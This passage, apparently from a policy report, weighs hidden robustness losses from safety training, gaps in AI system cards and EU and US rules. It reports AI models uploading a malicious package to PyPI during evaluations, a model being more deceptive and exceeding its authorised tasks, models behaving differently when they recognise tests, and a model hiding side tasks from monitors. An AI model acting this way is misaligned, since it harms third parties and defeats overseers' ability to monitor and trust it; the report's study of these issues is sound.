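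The experiment did not involve safety training, and recovering from corrupted input differs from recovering after losing a component. Disabling up to all eight attention heads in any one layer of the small model barely affected its ability to cope with corruption. The experiment also used only 100 test sequences per condition, so an accuracy of 50% could be off by about 10 points either way. Still, the increase from 40% to 90% is too large to explain by chance and shows that researchers can measure a margin and sometimes restore it.

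### Putting a price on the loss

The expected cost of the hidden loss is:

P(stressor) × increase in P(failure given the stressor) × cost of a failure

Suppose that a company expects a stressor, such as a rushed compression of its model, with a probability of 0.2 over the next year. If it strikes, the chance of a serious failure is 0.05 for the helpful-only model and 0.15 for the safety-trained one. A failure costs $10 million. All these numbers are invented. The expected hidden cost is:

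0.2 × (0.15 − 0.05) × $10 million = $200,000

A $150,000 repair that removes the whole increase would be worth buying. It saves more than it costs if the stressor's probability is above 0.15, since 0.15 × 0.10 × $10 million is $150,000. If the repair removed only half the increase, it would save $100,000, which is less than its cost, so the company should not buy it.

The company might repair the model by fine-tuning it on corrupted input. For compression, *Quantization Undoes Alignment* suggests simulating low precision during alignment training, so that the model learns safe behaviour that survives low precision. The company would then have to repeat the damage tests to measure how much of the loss the repair had removed.

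The estimate is also less exact than it looks. If the two failure rates came from 300 independent trials each, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15. The expected cost would then range from about $100,000 to $300,000, so the company couldn't be sure the repair was worth buying. In practice, the trials would produce wrong answers, not $10 million failures, so the company would also have to estimate how often a wrong answer leads to a serious loss.

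Pan and colleagues measure risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity, but warn that most failures by AI agents are harmless while a few are catastrophic. An average can hide those few. If 99 failures in 100 cost $1 million each and one costs $901 million, the average is $10 million. A company that could not survive the largest loss might reasonably pay more than $200,000 to avoid the risk.

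The company should then compare the hidden loss with the harm that safety training prevents. Suppose that safety training cuts the yearly chance of a $50 million misuse incident from 3% to 1%, and that the ordinary alignment tax costs $100,000 in lost sales:

| Expected yearly cost | Helpful-only | Safety-trained | Safety-trained and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | $1,500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
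| Ordinary alignment tax | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Hidden robustness loss | $0 | $200,000 | $0 |
| Repair | $0 | $0 | $150,000 |
| Total | $1,500,000 | $800,000 | $750,000 |

With these numbers, the hidden loss is a reason to repair the model. It would be a reason to skip safety training only if it exceeded $900,000 and no cheaper repair existed. The result also depends on whose costs the company counts. Much of the harm from misuse falls on other people, so a company that counted only its own losses could wrongly conclude that safety training wasn't worthwhile.

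The benefit of safety training can also shrink under stress. Li and Kim found that harmless fine-tuning made chat models much more likely to give harmful answers, which would raise the 1% chance of misuse in the example. Researchers should therefore plot a second damage curve for safe behaviour. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) describes a possible trade-off between the two curves. A 1.7-billion-parameter model that learned safety during pretraining largely kept it after fine-tuning, but was less capable than a similar model with ordinary pretraining. In effect, its developers accepted a higher ordinary tax for more durable safety.

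### Nobody knows how often stressors strike

The probability of 0.2 is the weakest number in the calculation. Iannillo and colleagues collected 57,240 discussions of software problems and other changes, and used them to estimate how common each type of tool fault is relative to the others. The discussions don't show how many tool calls worked, so nobody can use them to calculate how often a call fails. People are also more likely to report persistent faults than ones that disappear.

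Pan and colleagues use records from self-driving cars in California to show how much the missing figure matters. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo reported 224 disengagements, in which a car left autonomous mode, and Zoox reported 58. But Waymo's cars had driven much further, and per thousand miles Zoox had about seven times as many disengagements (0.593, compared with 0.083 for Waymo). For AI agents, the equivalent of miles could be hours of work or tool calls, but no public collection of field records yet links failures to either.

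A developer can partly avoid the problem. Operators choose some stressors themselves, so a company that always compresses its models to 4 bits can set that probability at 1. For other stressors, the developer can publish the break-even probability instead of guessing the real one. If the break-even is 0.15 a year, an operator who expects the stressor about once every two years knows the repair is worthwhile. An operator who can't tell whether the chance is 5% or 30% can't decide from the calculation alone, but will know which records to start keeping.

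### A model's parts aren't separate

Reliability engineers calculate the value of a spare from the failure rates of separate parts, but language models don't divide cleanly into parts. When Kum and colleagues removed the coding parameters from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its score on school mathematics problems also fell from 81.5 to 18.0, whereas the control removal left it at 74.5. The same parameters evidently supported both abilities. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that they fail independently.

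The protocol avoids this calculation because it measures the whole model's performance after damage. If a part and its backup fail together, the damage curve includes the effect on performance. But the protocol can't show where to add redundancy, so developers still couldn't use the formulas for redundancy allocation.

Stressors can also interact. A model might still work when it is compressed or when its tools are faulty, but fail when both happen together. Adding up the losses measured for each stressor separately would miss this. Testing every combination would be impractical, so researchers should test the ones operators are likely to meet, such as compression followed by fine-tuning.

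### Ablation creates unnatural conditions

Removing a component can put a model into a state that never occurs in ordinary use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that this is common across several methods of altering a network's internal activity. In its constructed examples, an alteration could activate normally inactive pathways and still produce the result the researcher expected. What looks like self-repair might likewise come from a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

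Researchers can reduce the problem by replacing a component's output with realistic values instead of zeros. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) lists several such methods and tests ways of detecting misleading interventions on cases with known answers. Compression also puts a model in a state it never reached during training, so such states can occur in real use. Gupta and colleagues found broadly the same trend with model size under quantisation as under ablation, though they quantised only the retrieval heads. Price estimates should therefore be based on the kinds of damage operators actually cause, and ablation should be used to investigate the reasons for the loss.

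### Developers could game a published margin

If customers or regulators started to compare margins, developers would have a reason to train their models specifically for the tests. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* found that the benefit of training Llama on corrupted text varied with the task and the type of corruption. This suggests that a developer could train on misspellings, publish a large margin for misspellings, and sell a model that still failed when words were missing. Damage curves can also cross, so a developer could choose the threshold at which its own model looked best.

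Training for the test is sometimes legitimate, since a model that learns to withstand 4-bit compression is more useful to anyone who compresses it to 4 bits. But the result is misleading when people take it as evidence that the model can withstand other kinds of damage. An outside tester could limit this by fixing the thresholds in advance, publishing whole curves and keeping some stressors secret. The tester would also need to replace the secret stressors from time to time, since developers would gradually learn them.

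### Why not just test behaviour?

A sceptic could accept all the replies above and still object that nobody needs to measure self-repair, since a developer worried about compression can compress the model and see whether it still works. This objection is largely right, because four of the five stressors in the protocol test behaviour directly, and the price depends on how often the model fails, whatever the mechanism.

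Component removal could still help with damage that nobody thought to test for and show developers what to repair. Internal measurements sometimes provide information that the output alone does not. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, a simple classifier read the model's internal activity at an early layer and estimated, before the model answered, whether it would fail. Flagging the 10% of inputs rated riskiest caught between 16% and 33% of all failures, compared with 10% for random flagging.

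But that classifier predicted failures on corrupted text. Nobody has shown that a margin for component removal predicts how well a model will withstand compression or fine-tuning. Until someone does, a developer with a limited budget should test the other four stressors first.

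## What do AI companies report about these costs?

AI companies openly report that making their models safe leads to refusals of harmless requests and delays new models. They publish much less about how safety training affects a model's other abilities, or how well a finished model works after it is damaged. Yet at least one leading company, Anthropic, already has most of what it would need to measure both.

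### What is in a system card?

A system card is the report that a company publishes with a new model on its abilities, risks and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, has more than 200 pages. About 40 of them cover capabilities such as coding, scientific work and using a computer. The rest mostly concern dangerous uses, alignment and the model's own welfare. The table compares the card's summary and list of contents with the costs and tests discussed so far:

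| Item | What the card includes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Scores before and after safety training | No section under this heading | Not listed |
| Comparison with a helpful-only model | A helpful-only version, used in a test of dangerous abilities | Partly reported |
| Over-refusal | A section on harmless requests | Reported |
| Calibration | How often the model declines to answer factual questions | Partly reported |
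| Consistency over repeated runs | Consistent answers in repeated interviews about the model's welfare | Partly reported |
| Performance under faults | Tests with malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads | Partly reported |
| Performance after compression or fine-tuning | No section under this heading | Not listed |
| Internal redundancy | A section on the model's internals, as part of the alignment assessment | Not listed |

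"Not listed" doesn't mean that Anthropic never ran the test. The company may have kept the result private or put it under another heading.

The card for the next versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out in November and has the same main safety sections. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful change in its description of the model's training. The September card has only one sentence on the aim of post-training, which was to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. A reader can't tell how much of the post-training was safety training.

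### New models compared with old ones

Companies usually report over-refusal by comparing a new model with an earlier one. For example, OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as a "Pareto improvement" on GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that Astra handled unsafe requests more safely and refused fewer harmless ones.

Anthropic's results were more mixed. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a similar pattern in computer security. Of the models tested, Opus 5.5 helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks most often and refused malicious requests least often. A lower refusal rate can therefore come from weaker safety behaviour as well as from better judgement, so a reader needs results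 for both harmless and harmful requests.

Even with both, comparing two generations doesn't give the alignment tax, because the newer model usually has better pretraining too. In this invented example, the finished model's score rises by 5 points while the tax triples:

| | Helpful-only version | Finished model | Alignment tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 81 | 80 | 1 |
| New model | 88 | 85 | 3 |

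A company that published only the middle column would appear to have made its model safer without any drawbacks. OpenAI's result means users get fewer needless refusals, but the alignment tax on other tasks could still be rising.

### The missing comparison is within reach

Anthropic could fill in the first column of that table for its own models. It keeps a helpful-only version of each one, and says outside testers receive versions "with harmlessness training, without it, or both".

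So far Anthropic has described using helpful-only versions of its models mainly to measure danger. One test asks a model to plan and run a simulated covert influence operation. A finished model might refuse, which would hide how capable it is. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people and partly because the test seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models.

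The same helpful-only version could also be run on ordinary capability benchmarks. For METR's (2026) review of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave the nonprofit evaluator scores on 212 benchmarks, covering this and other Anthropic models. Running even a tenth of those benchmarks on the helpful-only version would give a useful estimate of the ordinary alignment tax. Compressing both versions and repeating the benchmarks would give a first measurement of the hidden loss.

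Anthropic would also have to define the baseline more precisely. It describes the helpful-only version as having no safeguards in the September card for Mythos 5.1, but as having "reduced safety training" in the card for Opus 5.5. If the reduced safety training had already lowered the new model's score in the example from 88 to 87, the measured tax would be 2 instead of 3.

### Some of the cost comes from filters

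The models Fable and Mythos have identical parameters. Fable has extra safeguards in biology and computer security, including classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block risky exchanges. Mythos has looser safeguards for organisations Anthropic has vetted.

Comparing Fable with Mythos would therefore measure the losses caused by the extra safeguards, not by safety training. Anthropic accepts that its classifiers block some harmless requests. It says that Fable 5.1's safeguards caused fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. The card's summary gives no false-alarm rate. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) invites biomedical and security organisations to apply for the less restricted version, so some legitimate users also have to spend time on paperwork.

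Anthropic chooses which version to test based on each evaluation's purpose and reports which one it used. The choice matters to customers because a Mythos score on a biology benchmark may overstate what a Fable user can get done.

Filters leave the model's parameters unchanged, so they can't use up its internal backups. A developer who relied more on filters and less on safety training might therefore avoid some hidden loss of robustness. But if the filters failed, a model with little safety training would have less protection.

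### Confidence, faults and readable reasoning

The published information on calibration is also partial. On factual questions without reference material, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net accuracy score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error.

Similar net scores can hide a difference that matters to users. Suppose one model answers 60 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, and declines 20. Another answers 66 correctly and 27 incorrectly, and declines 7. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives net scores of 40 and 39. But the second model gives 6 more right answers and 7 more wrong ones, and whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a mistake does. A calibration test would also show whether users can rely on either model's stated confidence to decide which answers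 to check.

Mowshowitz quotes a different finding about confidence from the November card. After an exercise with teams of biologists, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" because it overestimated the originality of minor variations on existing work. This finding concerns the model's judgement of ideas and does not include a calibration error.

Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on one outside benchmark of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or document so that an agent will follow them. Resisting such an attack is a different skill from coping with a broken tool or a garbled file, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well the model handles those faults.

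Anthropic reports more about readable reasoning. It found that Mythos 5.1 is among its most capable models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Nobody had a suitable benchmark for controlling reasoning when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, but both of Anthropic's latest Mythos cards have a section on this ability. Companies can evidently report a new kind of cost once someone has built a test for it.

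Google's report on an accidental penalty in a Gemini 4 Argon training run is closer to what a reader needs, because it compares similar runs with and without pressure on the model's reasoning. As of 23 November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, which lists short reports on its models, had an entry for Argon but no separate entry for the later Gemini 4 Carbon or Gemini 4 Neon.

### How far can readers trust the results?

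Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It wrote that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", and told readers to consider the model's remaining failures, the limits of monitoring and the model's awareness of being tested.

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong user cheema (2026) examines how Anthropic reports this for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity to check whether it was treating a situation as a test and whether that shaped a substantive choice. It found both in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema argues that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

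The same problem could distort a comparison between a helpful-only model and its safety-trained copy. If safety training made the copy better at recognising tests, it might behave more carefully in them than in ordinary use, and the comparison would then overstate its robustness.

Anthropic has also found more severe forms of some behaviour it had described in earlier cards. It investigated incidents in which Claude models acted on the real internet during cybersecurity evaluations. The models tended to disregard evidence that they were doing so, and were willing to take harmful actions to complete a task. In the most worrying case, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. After the incidents, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from very low to low.

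These incidents are a reason not to treat a brief, reassuring result in a system card as proof that a problem is small, although they don't concern lost backups.

### Models that anyone can change

Testing after compression matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, for example, has an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows users to modify the model and distribute the result, and its web page includes commands for running it on their own machines. Anthropic decides how to store Claude's parameters, but each operator of Gemma can make a different choice, so a score for the original version of Gemma covers fewer of the conditions in which people will use it.

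Open weights also make this gap easier to fill, because independent researchers can compress Gemma, fine-tune it or remove its components without asking Google. That is why so much research on self-repair and pruning uses open models. But to find out how much of any fragility comes from safety training, researchers would need a helpful-only version from the same pretraining run. Unless the developer released one, they would have to train it themselves, and their version might differ from the official model in other ways.

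A developer could help with little effort by publishing scores at the precisions people commonly use, such as 16, 8 and 4 bits. These should include refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests as well as capability benchmarks.

### Delays and withheld releases

Companies have been more specific about time. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

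Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

These delays are part of the alignment tax in its original sense of extra time, but they are hard to convert into a figure for one model. Anthropic's six weeks cover security as well as alignment, and smaller experiments continue in the meantime, so the company doesn't lose a full six weeks of research. OpenAI probably reused some of its work on GPT-6.1 in the next version, so it would have lost less than a whole model's worth of work.

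A delay also doesn't measure robustness, because the extra weeks could go into tests that find a hidden loss or into more safety training that causes one. Still, a company that will postpone a model for six weeks could probably make time for a basic comparison under compression, which would take a few days of computing.

### Could outside reviewers fill the gaps?

What outsiders can measure depends on what the company lets them use:

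| Access | What a reviewer could measure |
|---|---|
| Ordinary access to the finished model | Over-refusal, consistency, and performance with corrupted input or failing tools |
| The same access to a helpful-only version | How much of each result comes from safety training |
| The parameters, or staff who will run tests on them | Performance after compression and fine-tuning, and self-repair |

METR's pre-release reviews have mostly used the first kind of access. For Mythos 5.1, METR had access to the model and its visible reasoning for 10 working days, along with the benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. It ran only a few tests of its own. METR was assessing whether the model could speed up AI research, so the review would not have revealed a loss of robustness.

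The arrangement also limits METR's independence. METR (2026) says in its summary for Mythos 5.2 that it worked without pay and wrote the first draft, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. METR based its observations on an early version of the model and refers readers to a later assessment for which it had much more internal information.

A deeper review examines a company's whole argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out eight claims about misalignment, including that models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. None of the eight is about how well the model works when something damages it.

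METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

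Such reviews can change what a company publishes. After reviewing another section of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) issued an updated review that anticipated changes to the report. It promised to update the review again if the public version differed in ways that affected its conclusions.

Both companies have since given outside reviewers more access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information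 and ask for a delay.

These arrangements make the missing tests possible. An embedded reviewer could ask for a helpful-only version of the model, have the company compress both it and the finished model, and publish only the difference in scores. Goodfire specialises in studying the internals of models, so it would be well suited to measuring self-repair. But neither company has said that its assessors will study robustness after safety training, and OpenAI's assessors could do so only if their agreed scope included it.

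Time would be another obstacle. According to Anthropic's account of the cybersecurity incidents, its initial agreement with METR is for eight weeks, and the two can extend it. In the ten weeks between 1 September and 9 November 2026, the company published cards for Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. A reviewer who spent eight weeks on one model's margin could finish after its replacement was on sale. The company would do better to run the tests itself for every version and let reviewers check a sample.

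### Why companies hold information back

The reason companies state most directly is confidentiality. Anthropic describes its training data as a proprietary mix, and OpenAI reserves the right to remove confidential information from its assessors' reports. Competitors could learn from a detailed account of how much safety training a model received and at which stage.

Companies may also withhold some robustness results for security reasons. Li and Kim disabled most of a chat model's refusals by removing a small share of its units. A map of the equivalent units in a leading model would help anyone who stole its parameters. Attackers could also use a helpful-only model's published scores on weapons tasks to learn what they would gain by getting past the public version's safeguards.

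Neither reason applies strongly to ordinary benchmarks. A company could state that safety training lowered its model's average score by 2 points, and by 5 points after compression to 4 bits, without revealing its data or the location of any component. Competitors would learn something about how efficient the company's methods are, and customers might prefer a model with a smaller loss, so commercial embarrassment may deter disclosure more than security concerns do.

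When a company needs to withhold something, reviewers can at least report whether it matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens by stating that the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

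## What do regulators ask for, and would it reveal the losses?

None of the main AI rules in the European Union or the United States requires a developer to compare a model's robustness before and after safety training. A company could comply with all of them while a hidden robustness loss stayed unreported. The reason differs from rule to rule:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Why a loss could stay unreported |
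|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 (high-risk systems) | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers report the robustness they tested and the problems they know about |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the Code of Practice (most advanced models) | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 | Reports cover evaluations relevant to systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Reports cover catastrophic risk |
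| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, due to take effect in January 2027 | Reports cover very large harms |
| NIST's risk management framework | Voluntary | Organisations choose what to measure |

### Europe's robustness rule

The EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It says providers may achieve this through "technical redundancy solutions", including backup or fail-safe plans. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, assess credit, or act as safety components in products such as medical devices.

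The word "may" makes redundancy optional, and the article doesn't specify whether the backup should be inside the model or outside it. A provider could install a second server running the same model. That would protect customers if the first server broke, but both copies would have the same weaknesses. The robustness guide from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has a section on redundancy and backup plans.

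Article 15 requires providers to declare a system's accuracy but not its robustness. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness against which the provider tested the system, and any known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level. If a provider tests a hiring system on CVs with spelling mistakes and finds a small loss, it has to report that loss. If it never tested a compressed version, it has no result to report, though a regulator could argue that compression was foreseeable. Even a thorough provider would report only how robust the finished system is, not how much safety training had changed its robustness.

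Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, but nobody has yet settled what that level is. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, cites the late preparation of technical standards as one reason compliance has been harder than expected. The amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpone the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private company could therefore buy a hiring system in November 2027 and use it for years without these rules applying to it.

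### Rules for the most advanced models

Article 15 covers only high-risk systems, as *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out. Separate articles cover general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT. Article 53 requires their providers to give companies that build on a model the information they need to understand its capabilities and limitations. But the minimum information listed in Annex XII includes items such as the model's architecture, licence and input formats but no robustness results.

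Providers of the most advanced models have four further duties under Article 55. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises these as evaluating models, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping models secure. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission could begin to enforce them in August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

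Companies can meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a company to send the EU's AI Office a Model Report before releasing a model. Measure 7.3 covers evaluation results "relevant to understanding the systemic risks", so whether a hidden loss would appear in the report depends on whether it bears on those risks. The chapter names four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. Companies must look for others too, including risks to critical infrastructure, but a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Poor performance on ordinary work after compression would rarely meet that condition.

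The chapter's requirements would reveal some related losses. Companies have to test whether their safety measures survive attacks, including fine-tuning meant to remove them, so they would probably notice if refusals were easy to remove. They should also report changes that make mitigations harder to assess, such as written reasoning becoming harder for humans to read. This could include the kind of change Google found after its accidental training penalty. The chapter also lists "lack of performance reliability" as a possible source of systemic risk, which gives the AI Office some grounds to ask about robustness.

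One exemption, however, relies on benchmark scores, which can miss a hidden loss. A company may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one if, among other conditions, it scores no higher on benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities. The company then has fewer duties to involve outside evaluators and to publish a summary of its report. A fragile model with unchanged scores could qualify. The company can't use the exemption if it knows of a difference that materially increased a systemic risk, but it might not know if it hadn't tested for one.

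Measure 3.5 could help outsiders make the missing comparison. Companies must give independent evaluators free access to the released model and to the version with the fewest safety measures, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. Companies normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. An evaluator could give both versions the same corrupted questions and compare the results. But the access is meant for monitoring systemic risk, and an evaluator with only an online interface to the models couldn't compress them.

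The chapter's introductory principles also acknowledge the ordinary alignment tax by encouraging methods that reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". But no measure requires a company to report how much of those capabilities its model lost.

### State laws and NIST's guidance

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a transparency report with each new model, including summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

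The definition of catastrophic risk in section 22757.11 determines what they can leave out. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must also help create a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. If compression made a model slightly worse at bookkeeping for thousands of businesses, the losses could exceed $1 billion in total without meeting this definition.

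Companies must also publish a report for a "substantially modified" version of a model, but large developers set their own criteria for what counts. They normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the report needs only a short description, whereas the EU's Code requires a root cause analysis. Each year California's Department of Technology will recommend whether to change the definitions of the models and developers that the law covers. The review doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so it is unlikely to extend the law to ordinary robustness.

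New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The version the legislature first passed covered harms on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's. Either threshold would exclude most hidden robustness losses. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, identifies Illinois as a third state with a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

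A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override such laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (June 2026).

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework recommends that organisations show that a system is reliable and document how far the results apply beyond the tested conditions. It also recommends that they record any important characteristics they will not or cannot measure. A developer that followed this last recommendation might at least disclose that it had never tested its model after compression, if it had thought of the problem.

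In 2026 NIST also published a draft method for evaluating AI systems, the TEVV-Athlon. Pan and colleagues describe it as a process in which evaluators state their objectives, design tests for the setting where people will use the system, take the measurements and then question the evidence. A before-and-after stress test would fit this method well, but evaluators would first have to make robustness one of their objectives.

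### How other industries regulate backups

Aviation regulators require redundancy. In a large airliner, no single failure may cause a catastrophe. Each type of catastrophic failure must also be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as about one per billion flight hours.

Since 2024, US rules have also limited how often a backup may have failed without anyone knowing. When a catastrophe would take two failures, and one of them could go unnoticed for more than one flight, the manufacturer must show that the combined probability of the hidden failures is no more than 1 in 1,000. Suppose a main part fails once in a million flight hours, and its backup has already failed, unnoticed, a thousandth of the time. Both are then out of action about once in a billion hours. If the backup had failed a tenth of the time, both would be out of action about once in ten million hours, 100 times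 as often, although the aircraft would perform just as well on an ordinary flight.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety equipment, has a similar limit. It defines four safety integrity levels. For equipment that acts only when something goes wrong, such as an emergency shutdown system, they are:

| Level | Average chance of a dangerous failure when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
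| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

A standby part that is dead 5% of the time would reach only level 1. To reach level 2, the company could run proof tests more often, buy a better part or add another spare. A developer has no comparable figure for a language model's internal backups, and no rule requires it to find one.

AI regulators couldn't simply copy these limits. Aircraft makers have decades of records showing how often pumps and valves fail, and a type of airliner can stay in service for decades with controlled changes to its design. AI companies may replace a model within months, and Pan and colleagues point out that registries of AI incidents can't supply failure rates.

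The numerical limits also apply mainly to hardware. Software doesn't wear out, and Butler and Finelli argued that no practical amount of testing could establish a failure rate as low as one per billion hours. Aviation rules and IEC 61508 therefore demand stricter design and review for software whose failure would do more harm. For the most critical aircraft software, engineers trace the code to written requirements, which nobody can do for a model's billions of parameters. A limit of one failure per billion hours would also mean little for a chatbot. The duty to check hidden backups is easier to apply to models, because developers can damage a copy of a model and see what happens.

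### What could regulators require?

A before-and-after stress test would measure the effect of safety training most directly. For each new model, a regulator could require scores for the helpful-only and finished versions, both at full precision and after a common form of compression, which would take four runs of each benchmark. The EU could add the results to the Model Report, where companies already have to compare a model's systemic risks with and without its safety measures. Setting a minimum score would be premature because nobody knows how large a margin a model needs. A few years of reports would supply some of the missing data.

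Retesting after modification would find losses that appear later. The EU's Code already requires a company to update its Model Report before releasing a deliberate change that seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. This duty mostly doesn't apply to other companies that modify the model, because under Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

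Computing power is a poor guide to how much a modification weakens a model. Ordinary fine-tuning, which made Li and Kim's chat models much less safe, uses a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train the original model. A better rule would require a short, fixed test after any change to the parameters, and a longer test if the scores fell.

The amended AI Act will help some of these companies. If one of them turns an existing AI system into a high-risk system, the original provider must tell it about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it access for testing. The original provider can avoid this by stating clearly that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The disclosure duty covers only known problems, so it would work much better alongside a requirement to test.

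Incident counts would be more useful if companies also reported hours of use or the number of tool calls. The Commission has to publish a template for monitoring high-risk systems by September 2027, and could include a field for these figures. California could do the same for the yearly summary of incidents it will produce from January 2027.

Even good counts can take years to show a trend. In the two years of Californian self-driving records that Pan and colleagues analysed, Waymo's rate of disengagements per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but the events were spread so unevenly that the researchers couldn't rule out no change. The falls at Cruise and Pony AI were clear, at about 7% and 14% a month. Disasters on the scale that SB 53 covers should be far rarer than disengagements, so regulators would learn more from counting frequent, minor failures. Those counts would help companies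 estimate how much a lost backup matters, but they couldn't show whether safety training had caused the loss.

### Objections to a reporting rule

Cost is a weak objection for the largest companies. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, all of which already run many benchmarks. Cost is a stronger objection for a small business that fine-tunes an open model, since a full set of stress tests could cost more than the fine-tuning. Regulators could give such businesses a free standard test, or exempt those whose models are used for low-risk work.

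Developers could also train for the required test. Keeping the stressors secret and publishing damage curves would make this harder, but a regulator also needs the power to punish misleading results. SB 53 bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a company's compliance with its own safety framework. A misleading claim about how well a model holds up under compression would usually fall outside that ban, so California would have to extend it or rely on consumer protection law.

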